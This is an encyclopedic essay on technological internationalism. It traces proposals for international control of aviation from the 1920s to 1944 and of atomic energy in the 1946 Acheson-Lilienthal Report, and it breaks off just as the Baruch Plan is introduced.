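# Technological internationalism: proposals for shared global control of powerful technologies, from atomic energy to AI

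## What technological internationalism is, and how it began with aircraft

Technological internationalism is the belief that certain modern technologies are too powerful to leave to separate states, and that these technologies and the experts who understand them make a stronger international order possible. People who hold it usually propose a new international body to own, run or police the technology. British and American campaigners did so for aircraft between the two world wars and for atomic energy in 1946. Others have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence.

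In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, a study of the years 1920 to 1950, the historian Waqar H. Zaidi describes technological internationalism as a combination of two beliefs. One was liberal internationalism, the view that states needed common law, regular cooperation and standing organisations such as the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The other was a faith in machines and experts. Internationalists thought that aviation, radio and later atomic energy were changing world affairs so deeply that managing them now took engineers and scientists rather than old-fashioned diplomats.

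These internationalists were also willing to use force, and the bodies they proposed would have had bombers, and after 1945 atomic bombs, to use against states that broke the rules. Zaidi calls this outlook liberal militarism. They reconciled it with their liberalism by regarding such bombing as police work under international law rather than war.

### Five forms of control

Proposals of this kind differ greatly in how much sovereignty (the right to run its own affairs without a higher authority) a state would have to give up. The list below starts with those that require giving up the least. The examples all come from the French Delegation (1932), whose proposals to a disarmament conference in Geneva include a clause of every kind.

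1. Prohibition on trust: governments promise not to do something and nobody checks, as with the French clause against incendiary, gas and germ bombs, which had no inspectors attached to it.
2. Inspection: states keep the technology and outsiders watch it, as the League would have watched the medium-weight bombers that France wanted to leave in national air forces.
3. Licensing: a state must ask first, as a government would have had to ask the League to approve the number, type and weight of the large aircraft on a route to its colonies.
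4. International ownership and operation: a common body does the work itself, like the air transport service under the League that alone could have built and flown other large civil aircraft.
5. An international armed force: a common body holds the weapons, as the League would have held the heaviest bombers, which their owners were to hand over to it.

An international armed force is the strong version of collective security, in which states treat an attack on any one of them as a concern for all. The League of Nations had a weak version. Each member could decide for itself whether to join in military action, and the League never used the mechanism, according to Brett Holman's history of the British campaign for an international air force, *World police for world peace* (2010). In 1945 the United Nations gave the decision to its Security Council. China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia),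 Britain and the United States have permanent seats on the council, and each can veto, or block, any decision of substance. The council therefore cannot order force against one of the five, or against a state that one of them chooses to protect.

Some internationalists wanted to start with practical services rather than weapons. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist in Britain, argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that governments should pool practical tasks one at a time, with railways organised across a continent, shipping between continents, and aviation and broadcasting worldwide. Each task would have an international body designed to suit it. Scholars call this approach functionalism. Functionalists expect that states that would never sign a world constitution will still give up small amounts of sovereignty for a useful service, and that countries that depend on shared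 services will find it increasingly hard to fight each other. Most of the aviation schemes had both a functionalist aim, to provide good air service, and a security aim, to deny neighbouring countries aircraft that could be used as bombers.

### Why airliners were a problem

British writers on air power came out of the First World War with a theory they called the knock-out blow. Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves, who had represented Britain on aviation questions at Geneva, made it popular with a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922. In the next war, he wrote, each side would immediately send thousands of bombers with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas against the other's great cities. According to the theory, terrified civilians would then force their government to surrender, perhaps within days. Hardly anyone believed that fighters could stop such a raid. Stanley Baldwin,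 a former prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Holman points out that fewer people remember another part of the speech, in which Baldwin spoke favourably, if without much hope, of abolishing all air forces and placing civil aviation under international control.

Civil aviation mattered because airliners were dual-use, meaning they could serve both civil and military purposes. An aircraft that could carry passengers and mail a long way could carry bombs just as far. Groves saw that if governments scrapped their air forces but left the airlines alone, a country could still deliver a knock-out blow with makeshift bombers, and Britain's airlines were few and weak compared with those on the Continent. Disarmament alone would therefore have made the problem worse, because converted airliners would have mattered more as warplanes became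 scarcer, and the country with the biggest airline would have become the strongest air power.

Zaidi's third chapter, *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), describes how internationalists used the argument from conversion in the following years to extend their demands from air forces to all of aviation.

### The French plan of 1932

André Tardieu, the French war minister, published his plan on 5 February 1932, before the general debate at Geneva had begun. The plan set different rules for aircraft according to their weight. National airlines could fly only aircraft too small for military use, and the League could requisition the international fleet of larger civil aircraft at any time. Each government would keep its light military aircraft unconditionally, but could keep medium ones only if it promised them to the League for joint action against an aggressor. Anything heavier would go to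 the League permanently. Tardieu left the weight limits blank for experts to fill in, and he promised aircraft makers in each country a fair share of the orders for the international fleet. The French text calls the internationalisation of civil aviation "the necessary condition" of the rest.

Two provisions show how hard the plan was to design. A country under air attack could immediately take back the bombers it had promised just by notifying the League, because no government would agree to wait for a committee's decision while it was being bombed. The plan would also take effect only after every party had ratified all of it, including compulsory arbitration of disputes and a definition of the aggressor, and the parties had not yet agreed on either.

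The German delegates asked where the disarmament was in the plan and, according to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, called it "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". They had reason to object. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, so its airliners were its only air power, and Tardieu proposed to take away the large ones while France kept its lighter warplanes. A. C. Temperley, a British military adviser at the conference, also thought that the plan's framers "did not mean to disarm at all", and papers in the French Foreign Ministry's archives support his view, according to *France and the World Disarmament Conference*. This is good evidence about French motives, but it does not settle whether the scheme could have worked, and other delegations thought parts of it were worth pursuing.

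The conference asked its Air Commission to study the civil half, and a League of Nations (1932) paper for that study held that internationalisation would serve both world security and "indubitable economic interests". In July the delegates resolved to prohibit bombing from the air. A later League of Nations (1932) paper listed supporting measures, including limits on the number and type of military aircraft, full publicity for civil ones, and an international regime for civil aircraft that exceeded the limits. The talks then faltered, and Germany walked out in October 1933. By 1934 the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, was taking a draft bombing ban around Paris. Time reported that the draft made an exception for police purposes in "outlying frontier regions" such as north-west India and Morocco, but it never led to a treaty.

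Henderson's exception drew on Britain's use of aircraft to hold down parts of its empire, including Iraq, a method observers thought cheap and effective. The second chapter of *Technological Internationalism and World Order* traces much of the belief in air power as a means of international enforcement to this experience. Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, wanted an international air force to take over the job of "preserving order in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation".

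### A police force for the air

British campaigners had their own schemes, which they pressed hardest as the conference was failing. David Davies, a philanthropist and former Liberal MP, founded the New Commonwealth Society in 1932 to campaign for an international police force. The cause also attracted Conservatives, including Winston Churchill, who became president of the society's British section in 1936. Labour's 1935 manifesto promised to propose abolishing national air forces, putting civil aviation under international control and creating an international air police.

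Holman thinks that perhaps the most influential plan was the one published in 1934 by Philip Noel Baker, a Labour politician and scholar of international relations. Noel Baker wanted a single corps that the League would recruit, arm and pay, with no loyalty to any national government. Its chief of staff would come from a small country, such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because the great powers would not trust one another's generals. Its bases would also be in small countries, so that no strong government could seize them. He thought a thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe at first and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were then spending on their air forces.

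Noel Baker wanted his air police to have only fighters, even though he thought air defence hopeless. He reasoned that once governments had disbanded their air forces, the police would face nothing worse than converted airliners, which purpose-built fighters could beat. If some got through anyway and the aggressor kept on bombing, the League would, as a last resort, mobilise and convert the rest of the world's civil aircraft to bomb its cities.

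A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin proposed a corporation, World Airways, that would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the world and take no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. The public would buy the shares at post offices. The company would not be allowed to insure its property against war, so that ordinary shareholders would lose money in any war anywhere and have a reason to oppose it. Governments could vote to use the fleet against an aggressor. The vote required a two-thirds majority that included the members of the League's Council, and countries at war were excluded from it.

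Critics objected for different reasons. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, argued that the League would have to become a super-state before it could command such a force, and that no nation would let it decide on war and peace. Davies replied that members had already given up the free right to make war when they signed the League's Covenant. The pacifist Helena Swanwick argued that a knock-out blow would come without warning, so the police would arrive too late to stop it and could only devastate the aggressor's people. She added that a government that expected the League to rule against it might strike early. The communist Tom Wintringham thought that only people in comfortable suburbs could assume that police are kind.

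Swanwick's point about timing is strong, and Noel Baker's hope that the force would deter attack merely by existing does not really answer it. But events ended the schemes before anyone could test the point. By 1937 it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join. L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and one of the idea's most stubborn advocates, calculated that a force facing a fully armed outsider would need a third more aircraft than the largest national air force, or about 3,000 machines. The earlier plan had been cheap only because it assumed that everybody would take part. After the Munich agreement of 1938, Charlton gave up on the idea for the near term and called for faster British rearmament. In 1941 George Orwell attacked H. G. Wells, who was still asking for world control of the air. Orwell wrote that everyone sensible agreed it was desirable, but "not one of the five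 great military powers would think of submitting".

Historians differ on what drove the movement. Holman attributes it to trust in international law and fear of the knock-out blow, and shows that enthusiasm rose and fell with both. Zaidi thinks fear is too narrow an explanation and reads the proposals as also expressing national enthusiasm for flying and pride in British air power. The two explanations are more compatible than their differing emphasis suggests, since only a country confident in its aircraft would expect to shape the international force that flew them.

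### Article 45

Allied success in the air during the Second World War revived the idea of an international air police force. Zaidi (2021), in *Air Power for a United Nations*, finds that its American and British supporters had mixed motives. The American supporters included advocates of international law and a lobby that wanted peacetime work for a swollen aircraft industry. The British supporters hoped to police the world jointly with the Americans. In 1944 the great powers included an air force in their draft for the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, and the provision became Article 45 of the UN Charter.

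The UN Charter provided for much less than Noel Baker's corps. Article 45 requires members to hold air-force contingents "immediately available" for combined action, on terms to be settled in agreements with the Security Council. The pilots and aircraft remain part of national air forces, and any permanent member can veto the action. Members never concluded the agreements. Holman blames the Cold War, and with the Soviet Union and the United States both holding vetoes, it is hard to see how the outcome could have been different. In *Technological Internationalism*, a short account for his publisher, Zaidi (2021) notes that the UN never formed an air force, though Article 45 is still in the Charter.

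### Chicago, 1944

Australia and New Zealand took up the civil half of the programme separately in January 1944, when they signed a pact that Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) has published as the *Australian – New Zealand Agreement* (1944). It called for an International Air Transport Authority that would control the world's main air routes and own every aircraft on them. Each country would keep its domestic services. If other states refused, the pact proposed a system of routes that the governments of the British Commonwealth would own and run.

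By September, the Australian government was reporting in a cable, *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the plan and that China apparently did too. The cable gives two reasons for persisting: civil air fleets might be misused, and unregulated competition would do harm as countries raced to dominate the world's air trade.

The commercial worry was reasonable. By 1944 most European airlines were grounded or barely flying, while American airlines, especially Pan American, had prospered. *Wings for Peace* (Zaidi, 2021) shows how far national interest shaped the competing ideals. The Labour Party's pamphlet of the same name proposed that a powerful international organisation run air transport, which would also have protected British aviation and held back the Americans. Most American internationalists agreed with their government and airlines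 that such a global technology needed as little regulation as possible.

Fifty-two states met in Chicago on 1 November 1944. The Soviet Union called its delegation back while it was on the way. Four drafts lay on the table, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which grew out of the meeting, describes how they differed:

| Draft | Powers of the international body |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Own and operate air services on the world's main routes |
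| United Kingdom | Allocate routes, fix fares and set the number of flights, with wide discretion |
| Canada | The same tasks, under fixed formulas |
| United States | Technical work and advice only |

The conference set aside the Australian and New Zealand draft within about a week. Daniel Sullivan, for New Zealand, warned that rivalry in the air would one day cause another war. Arthur Drakeford, the Australian minister, argued that supervision and sanctions would be easier if every nation shared ownership. Brazil put forward a motion that called the aim sound but its adoption premature. Adolf Berle, head of the American delegation, warmly praised the proposers but backed Brazil, arguing that nobody had yet created an instrument to which nations could entrust so much of their fate.

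Accounts of the vote conflict. The Press Association's *World Aviation*, published in the *New Zealand Herald*, reported that only the two proposers voted against Brazil's motion. In *Drakeford to Forde*, a cable sent home after the debate, Drakeford (1944) reported that other states also dissented, that Afghanistan spoke strongly in favour of the plan and that France, to general surprise, supported it too. Drakeford had a reason to make the defeat look better than it was. But the newspaper also describes the French trying to save the plan, so its headline claim of "no support" cannot be right. The French suggested a trial on a single route, which the chairman ruled out of order.

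The remaining dispute was between Britain, which wanted order in the air, and the United States, which wanted freedom, as ICAO's history of the conference puts it. Telegrams between Churchill and Roosevelt did not settle it, so the delegates left the economic articles out of the convention they signed in December. The convention set up ICAO, which came into being on 4 April 1947 after a provisional body had filled in. Governments would exchange air routes with each other in pairs, while ICAO would set common technical standards. The conference had already drafted some 188 pages of technical annexes on airworthiness, air traffic control and similar matters. ICAO now has 193 member states.

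That result fits Mitrany's functionalism fairly well. Governments would not share ownership, fares or bombers, but they would share rules for landing safely in fog, because a country gains nothing by keeping its own rules. Sharing ownership was different because the country with the largest fleet would have had to give up the most. The idea still had some support after the war. Britain's Labour government, in office from 1945, came to believe that an international owner of the main routes would be best, and New Zealand and Australia raised the matter again at ICAO's assembly in 1948, as the press report *Civil Aviation Control* records. By then internationalists had mostly turned their attention to atomic energy.

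### From the aeroplane to the bomb

Historians disagree about how much they took with them. Most accounts of atomic internationalism have begun in August 1945. In this older view, the bomb created the demand for international control, and the scientists who had built it led the campaign. Zaidi cites Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), a history of the American scientists' movement, as an example. He argues that two decades of debate about aircraft had already laid the foundation for atomic internationalism.

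The resemblances support his view. In 1932 internationalists had proposed leaving light aircraft to individual nations and giving heavy aircraft to an international body. The Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to own uranium and run the dangerous atomic plants, rested on a similar division between safe and dangerous activities. Some campaigners even kept the idea of an international air police and proposed arming it with atomic bombs. Still, people who face two dual-use technologies may reach the same answer twice without copying. David Lilienthal, a leading figure in American atomic policy, later said that the bomb's "revolutionary destructive power" had driven him and his colleagues towards a single grand solution.

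Zaidi's case is therefore stronger on the form of the atomic plans than on why a great power adopted one. At Chicago in November 1944, the American government would accept an international aviation body only for technical work and advice. In June 1946 it proposed international ownership of the most powerful weapon technology in the world, on which it had a monopoly. The aviation schemes were familiar throughout those nineteen months, and the difference by 1946 was the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

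## The 1946 plan for an international owner of atomic energy

A few people inside the wartime bomb project had argued for international control more than a year before Hiroshima. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British told him about the secret project they shared with the Americans. He wrote a memorandum for President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944, and the two men talked at length in August. Bohr (1950) printed long extracts from the memorandum in *Open Letter to the United Nations*.

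Bohr pointed out that the project, though immense, had turned out smaller than expected, and that the work kept turning up easier ways to make the explosive. Other countries could therefore follow, and any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". To prevent a secret race, governments would have to open up their industries and even their military preparations. They would hardly consider this unless they were all guaranteed common security in return. Bohr wanted the Americans and British to raise the matter with their allies during the war, before the bomb was finished. He thought governments could judge one another's sincerity only once each had to say what it would concede.

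In a second memorandum, dated 24 March 1945, he warned that a late approach might look like an attempt at coercion. He also outlined a system in which governments would keep their own plants, subject to an international right to supervise every major technical enterprise. A standing committee of experts would follow the science and recommend changes to the controls.

Roosevelt and Churchill had already signed a note in September 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), in which they rejected any suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. "Tube Alloys" was the British code word for the project.

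Roosevelt did not show the note to his advisers, but Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, was alarmed by what he gathered from him. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush told his colleague James Conant that the president seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". The two men then wrote their own proposal. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, they estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and they hoped to prevent a race through free exchange of all scientific information. An international organisation would oversee the exchange and have unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military sites throughout the world. Neither Bush nor Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, passed the proposal to Roosevelt.

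Much of the American debate in 1945 depended on that estimate. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, which would give the United States a long-lasting advantage and little reason to share it. If Bush and Conant were right, international control would end the American monopoly only a few years early. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

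### The Agreed Declaration

In September 1945 Stimson proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly and offer to stop work on weapons if the Soviet Union did the same. The cabinet was unenthusiastic, and in opinion polls about 70 per cent of Americans objected to sharing atomic secrets. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with, but he achieved almost nothing at a conference in London, according to the Department of Energy.

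On 3 November Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper, with the British and Canadian prime ministers due in Washington a week later. Bush proposed three stages. Countries would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, such as on industrial uses, and set up an inspection system. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Bush wanted to negotiate through the United Nations, which Stimson had specifically warned against. Byrnes liked the idea because he would not have to deal with the Soviets directly, at least for a while.

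Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves (1945) tentatively suggested that the country would go on making the explosive material, but could announce, when the talks had reached a suitable point, that it would assemble no more of it into bombs. It would store the material in bars for future power stations and invite inspectors once a workable system existed. The United States would lose only the ability to use the material without warning.

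On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman read reporters the Agreed Declaration, which he had signed with Mackenzie King of Canada and Clement Attlee, by now Britain's prime minister. Bush had drafted most of it. The text, which the Truman Library (1945) has published, gives three reasons for control:

1. Atomic weapons are "means of destruction hitherto unknown".
2. There can be no adequate military defence against them.
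3. No single nation can in fact have a monopoly of them.

The case for international control depends on all three claims, because with a good defence or a lasting monopoly the United States could have protected itself alone. The three leaders offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that did the same, but would hold back industrial details until there were enforceable safeguards. They also admitted that no safeguards would by themselves stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

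They asked for a United Nations commission to make proposals on four subjects: exchanging basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national armaments, and protecting states that complied from those that cheated, "by way of inspection and other means". The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to this in Moscow in December and put the commission under the Security Council, as Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported. The General Assembly approved it on 24 January 1946, according to the American chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*. The Soviet Union had accepted a commission and its agenda, but not any particular form of control.

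The American government still had no plan to bring to the commission. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Bush, Conant and Groves among its members. The committee gave the work to a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that owned dams and sold electricity. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. None of the five was a diplomat. They worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks, and on 16 March they completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

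### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In this reaction, a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in significant amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. But fewer than one in a hundred of its atoms are uranium-235, the isotope, or variety, that a uranium bomb requires.

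There were two ways to turn uranium ore into bomb material. A separation plant, like those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, could concentrate the uranium-235, or a reactor, then called a pile, could turn some of the ordinary uranium into plutonium for another plant to extract, as at Hanford in Washington state. Either product then went to a weapons laboratory. A reactor could also turn thorium, another heavy metal, into bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start with.

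*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that control would be vastly more difficult if anyone could get atomic energy out of clay or iron. But every route started with uranium, and rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, so an international body would have a limited area to survey. The report claimed only that this assessment would hold for the next decade or two.

They also wrote that, at least for the foreseeable future, nobody would be able to maintain on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952. Since a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, a body that controlled all uranium would have had some control over the new weapon as well.

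### The case against inspection alone

The consultants first considered the obvious proposal in 1945, under which states would promise not to make atomic weapons and inspectors would check, and unanimously concluded that it offered "no prospect of security". They thought any system would need inspection, but believed inspection would fail if states could run the whole production chain themselves and had only promised not to take the last step of making weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives both technical and political reasons, with more weight on the political ones.

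The 1946 plan was based on the premise that atomic energy, like aviation, is dual-use. Mining uranium, enriching it and making plutonium are steps towards both a power station and a bomb. A treaty against atomic weapons would therefore ban these activities only when they were meant for making a bomb, and inspectors would have to look for evidence of that intent inside legal plants.

An inspection body that did no research of its own would also fall behind the science and soon be unable to recognise new dangers. Its inspectors could not look intelligently for a process they had never heard of, and the people running a plant might have discovered one and be hiding it. The Oak Ridge plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but the consultants noted that no law of nature required a separation plant to be so easy to spot.

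Good people would not want the work either, because it would consist of auditing and suspecting, with no prospect of building anything. The consultants thought it might attract the sort of man who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. The Report's chapter on peaceful uses contrasted this work with the airlines, which were growing and had no trouble finding able young staff.

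The consultants also cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank, go through industrial records and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Foreigners with special privileges would be doing this every day, and sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten them, or accuse someone else of doing so. The consultants expected Americans to find the inspections as obnoxious as anyone else would.

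Last, a government that merely feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to begin secret work of its own, even if it had signed the treaty honestly.

The figure of 300 inspectors has been cited for longer than it deserves as evidence. The consultants didn't show how they reached it, and 300 is not an impossible number for one giant factory. Their stronger argument is that even with enough inspectors, rival governments would legally build up stocks of bomb material, and each could then break the treaty quickly. That objection applies to any system that leaves such plants under national control, including the one governments later adopted.

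### One reactor under two systems

The consultants proposed to change what was illegal by denying states and private firms any right to carry out the dangerous steps. An international body would carry them out instead. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* illustrates the difference with the example of a reactor that makes plutonium.

Suppose a government builds such a reactor under a treaty that bans bombs and relies on inspection. It says it wants heat and power. The reactor is legal, and so is the plutonium, which can fuel other reactors. Inspectors must measure what goes in and out, follow the plutonium to its store, and trust that nobody has tampered with the instruments. Then some of the plutonium appears to be missing. The cause could be an accounting error, a thief or a weapons programme, and the government insists it is an error. Other governments have to decide what it intends, while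 someone may already be turning the missing plutonium into a bomb. Its neighbours, who are also suspicious, have the same legal right to build reactors.

If only the international body may build plutonium reactors, a government breaks the agreement as soon as it starts building one, before it has made any plutonium and whatever its explanation. The same is true earlier in the chain, where opening a uranium mine would be enough to count as what the consultants called a "red light". It is much easier to establish that a forbidden plant exists than to prove that someone is misusing a permitted one.

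International ownership makes a violation easy to judge, but someone still has to find it. The consultants conceded, in the Report's chapter on the Authority's functions, that a government could camouflage a plant or put it somewhere remote. But they did not believe a country could hide everything it would need to make enough bombs to matter: a mine, a refinery, reactors or a separation plant, and a weapons laboratory.

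If the international body suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a tribunal such as the International Court. If the tribunal found the evidence adequate, it might ask the government to let the inspectors in. The consultants suggested this procedure because it infringed sovereignty so little, but for the same reason a government with a secret plant could refuse, and probably would. That refusal would be another danger signal. The consultants did not work out how other governments should respond to such signals, and Bernard Baruch later made punishment central to the American proposal.

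### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants called their international body the Atomic Development Authority. They left open whether it should be a commission of the United Nations or something more like a corporation. Under their plan, it would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, and its geologists could return to any region when new knowledge gave them reason to. It would run the mines and refineries, sell by-products such as vanadium and radium, and build and operate all separation plants and all reactors that produced plutonium.

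The agency would also be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. The consultants thought it needed this research to enforce the ban, because a new discovery could make another material dangerous. They did not want national laboratories to be the first to find out.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave the Authority only part of the field. Its chapter on safe and dangerous activities said that a complete monopoly "would be hard to live under" and would bring back some of the irritation and deceit that inspections were expected to cause. The report therefore divided activities by whether they helped solve one of a bomb-maker's three problems: getting the ore, making the fissile material, and turning it into a weapon.

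| Activity | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, less strictly, thorium | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only |
| Running plutonium reactors and extraction plants | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel | States and firms, under licence, with frequent visits |
| Small research reactors using "denatured" fuel | States and firms, under licence, with occasional visits |
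| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone |

Under the licensing system, the Authority would keep title to all the fissile material it made and only lease it out, with each lease giving its staff a right of entry. A laboratory that wanted a research reactor would submit its design for approval and advice. The Authority's visiting staff would be working scientists and engineers who could help with the reactor as well as check it, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than ordinary inspectors would. The Authority could also choose its own methods to make auditing easier, and might leave a deposit unmined because the output would be hard to account for. The consultants hoped that only raw materials would need systematic inspection.

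The consultants estimated that the Authority's dangerous plants, which would make the fuel for licensed reactors, would generate about as much power as the reactors themselves, or roughly half of the world's atomic electricity. The Authority could deliver the power at the gate of each plant and leave the host country to distribute it.

The consultants wanted the charter to require a "strategic balance" among nations in where the Authority put its plants, so the need for electricity would not be the main consideration. They did not expect a few United Nations guards to hold a plant against the country around it. But if a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have similar ones on theirs. The plants' design and small stocks would also slow that government down. The consultants estimated that it would need a year or more to make enough bombs to have an important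 influence on a war, which would give other countries time to prepare.

The plan offered warning but did not promise prevention. If the agreement collapsed, several countries would start an atomic arms race at about the same time, using plants that the Authority had built for them. Some of these countries might never have built their own. The consultants thought this was better than the position in 1946, when all the plants were in the United States and other governments had only American good intentions to rely on. They did not define the right balance of plants among countries, and it is hard to see how they could have, since any distribution that seemed fair to the Soviet Union would have looked dangerous to many in Washington.

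### The trouble with denaturing

Opening power reactors to states and firms depended on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium, so that they would still work as fuel but would not readily make a bomb. The Authority would mix in another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so no ordinary chemical process could separate them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stated that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the added isotope. A government that took the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs from it.

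They warned that new developments might change this assessment. But they could not publish the physics, and journalists gave their own accounts. Time called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan.

Groves then called together a group of leading Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from Lilienthal's board. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, less than two weeks after it had published the plan. The scientists explained that in some cases denatured material could still be used in a weapon, though a much less effective one. To separate the isotopes again, a country would need plants like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take between one and three years. A country that already had such plants would need only some months. The scientists thought it unwise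 to count on denaturing for even a year's delay unless there was good reason to believe that no such plants existed.

The scientists said, correctly, that nobody had proposed to rely on denaturing alone, and they still expected it to help. But their statement damaged the plan more than its calm tone suggests. The consultants had been able to classify full-sized power reactors as safe because the fuel would be denatured. Without denatured fuel, either the Authority would have had to run all atomic power, which the consultants had said people would find hard to live under, or governments would have held usable bomb material under inspection, which the consultants had said could not work. The statement also meant that the safety of every licensed reactor depended on finding secret separation plants, so the plan needed more detective work than the consultants had hoped.

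### An international corps of experts

The plan relied heavily on the Authority's staff, who had to be at least as good as the best national scientists or they would miss important discoveries. The consultants also wanted them recruited from many countries, with attention to a fair distribution. In 1946 these aims conflicted. The Report's chapter on the transition describes the American lead as consisting partly of skills that people could gain only by making atomic weapons. Recruiting for ability would therefore have produced a largely American staff, with some British and Canadian colleagues. To balance nationalities, the Authority would have had to begin by training people from other countries to make atomic weapons.

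Some of the international authority's staff would eventually have returned to their own countries. The consultants accepted that knowledge would spread, and even welcomed it, because they thought international control could not last without shared knowledge. But if the agreement had broken down, every country that had supplied staff would have had people who knew how to run the plants.

Philip Noel Baker wanted the pilots of his air police to owe no loyalty to any national government. Lilienthal's board hoped for much the same from physicists and mining engineers, and expected interesting work to unite them. Interesting work may well have been a sound way to recruit them, but it didn't settle what a Soviet or an American engineer would do if his own government took over the plant. The consultants' main answer to that problem was again to distribute the plants among countries, which did not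 require anybody to be loyal.

Supervising the Authority raised another difficulty. The plan suggested that the Security Council might oversee it in roughly the way that congressional committees oversee American agencies. But each permanent member of the Council has a veto, which members of congressional committees normally do not have.

### The bombs in the meantime

The consultants expected the Authority to take on its work in stages. It would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them, because nothing else would be safe until it had done so. It would take over production plants later and leave work on explosives until last. The United States would release its knowledge in the same order. While governments debated the plan, they would get enough theory to judge it. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was created, but how to build the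 bomb would stay secret until the final stage.

In the letter accompanying the plan, included in Barnard and colleagues' report, Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save as much as one year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb in five. Lilienthal's board thought the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever anyone did. The board also assured readers that if the agreement collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would still have its plants and would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

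That assurance may have made the plan easier to accept in Washington, but it would have been less welcome in Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to let in foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium in the first stage, while the Americans kept their bombs and went on making more. Acheson's committee wrote that the United States would have to stop production "at some stage", but that neither the plan nor the committee's letter implied any specific time. Bush and Groves, who both signed the letter, had suggested four months earlier that the United States could announce during the negotiations that it would assemble no more bombs, which would have given the Soviet Union an early concession.

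Lilienthal's board left the dates blank because it held that a control system could work under many different timetables, so the choice was a matter for governments to negotiate. This reasoning is right as engineering but less convincing as politics. The board had argued that a government's fear of its rivals would wreck any agreement that left those rivals free to prepare a bomb, yet for an unstated number of years its own plan would have left one country with bombs already made.

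The State Department published the plan on 28 March 1946 as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy. Truman had chosen Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch changed the plan before presenting it in June.

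## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet reply and the failure to agree, 1946–1949

Bernard Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. Truman chose him to represent the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early atomic diplomacy (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Baruch had the power to make policy, and he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He picked friends and associates as his advisers, few of whom knew much about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted the appointment.

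### Baruch's version

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". He kept the Atomic Development Authority that Lilienthal's board had designed, an international body that would own uranium and dangerous plants. His one major change was to add enforcement, according to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office (OSTI). Lilienthal's board had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

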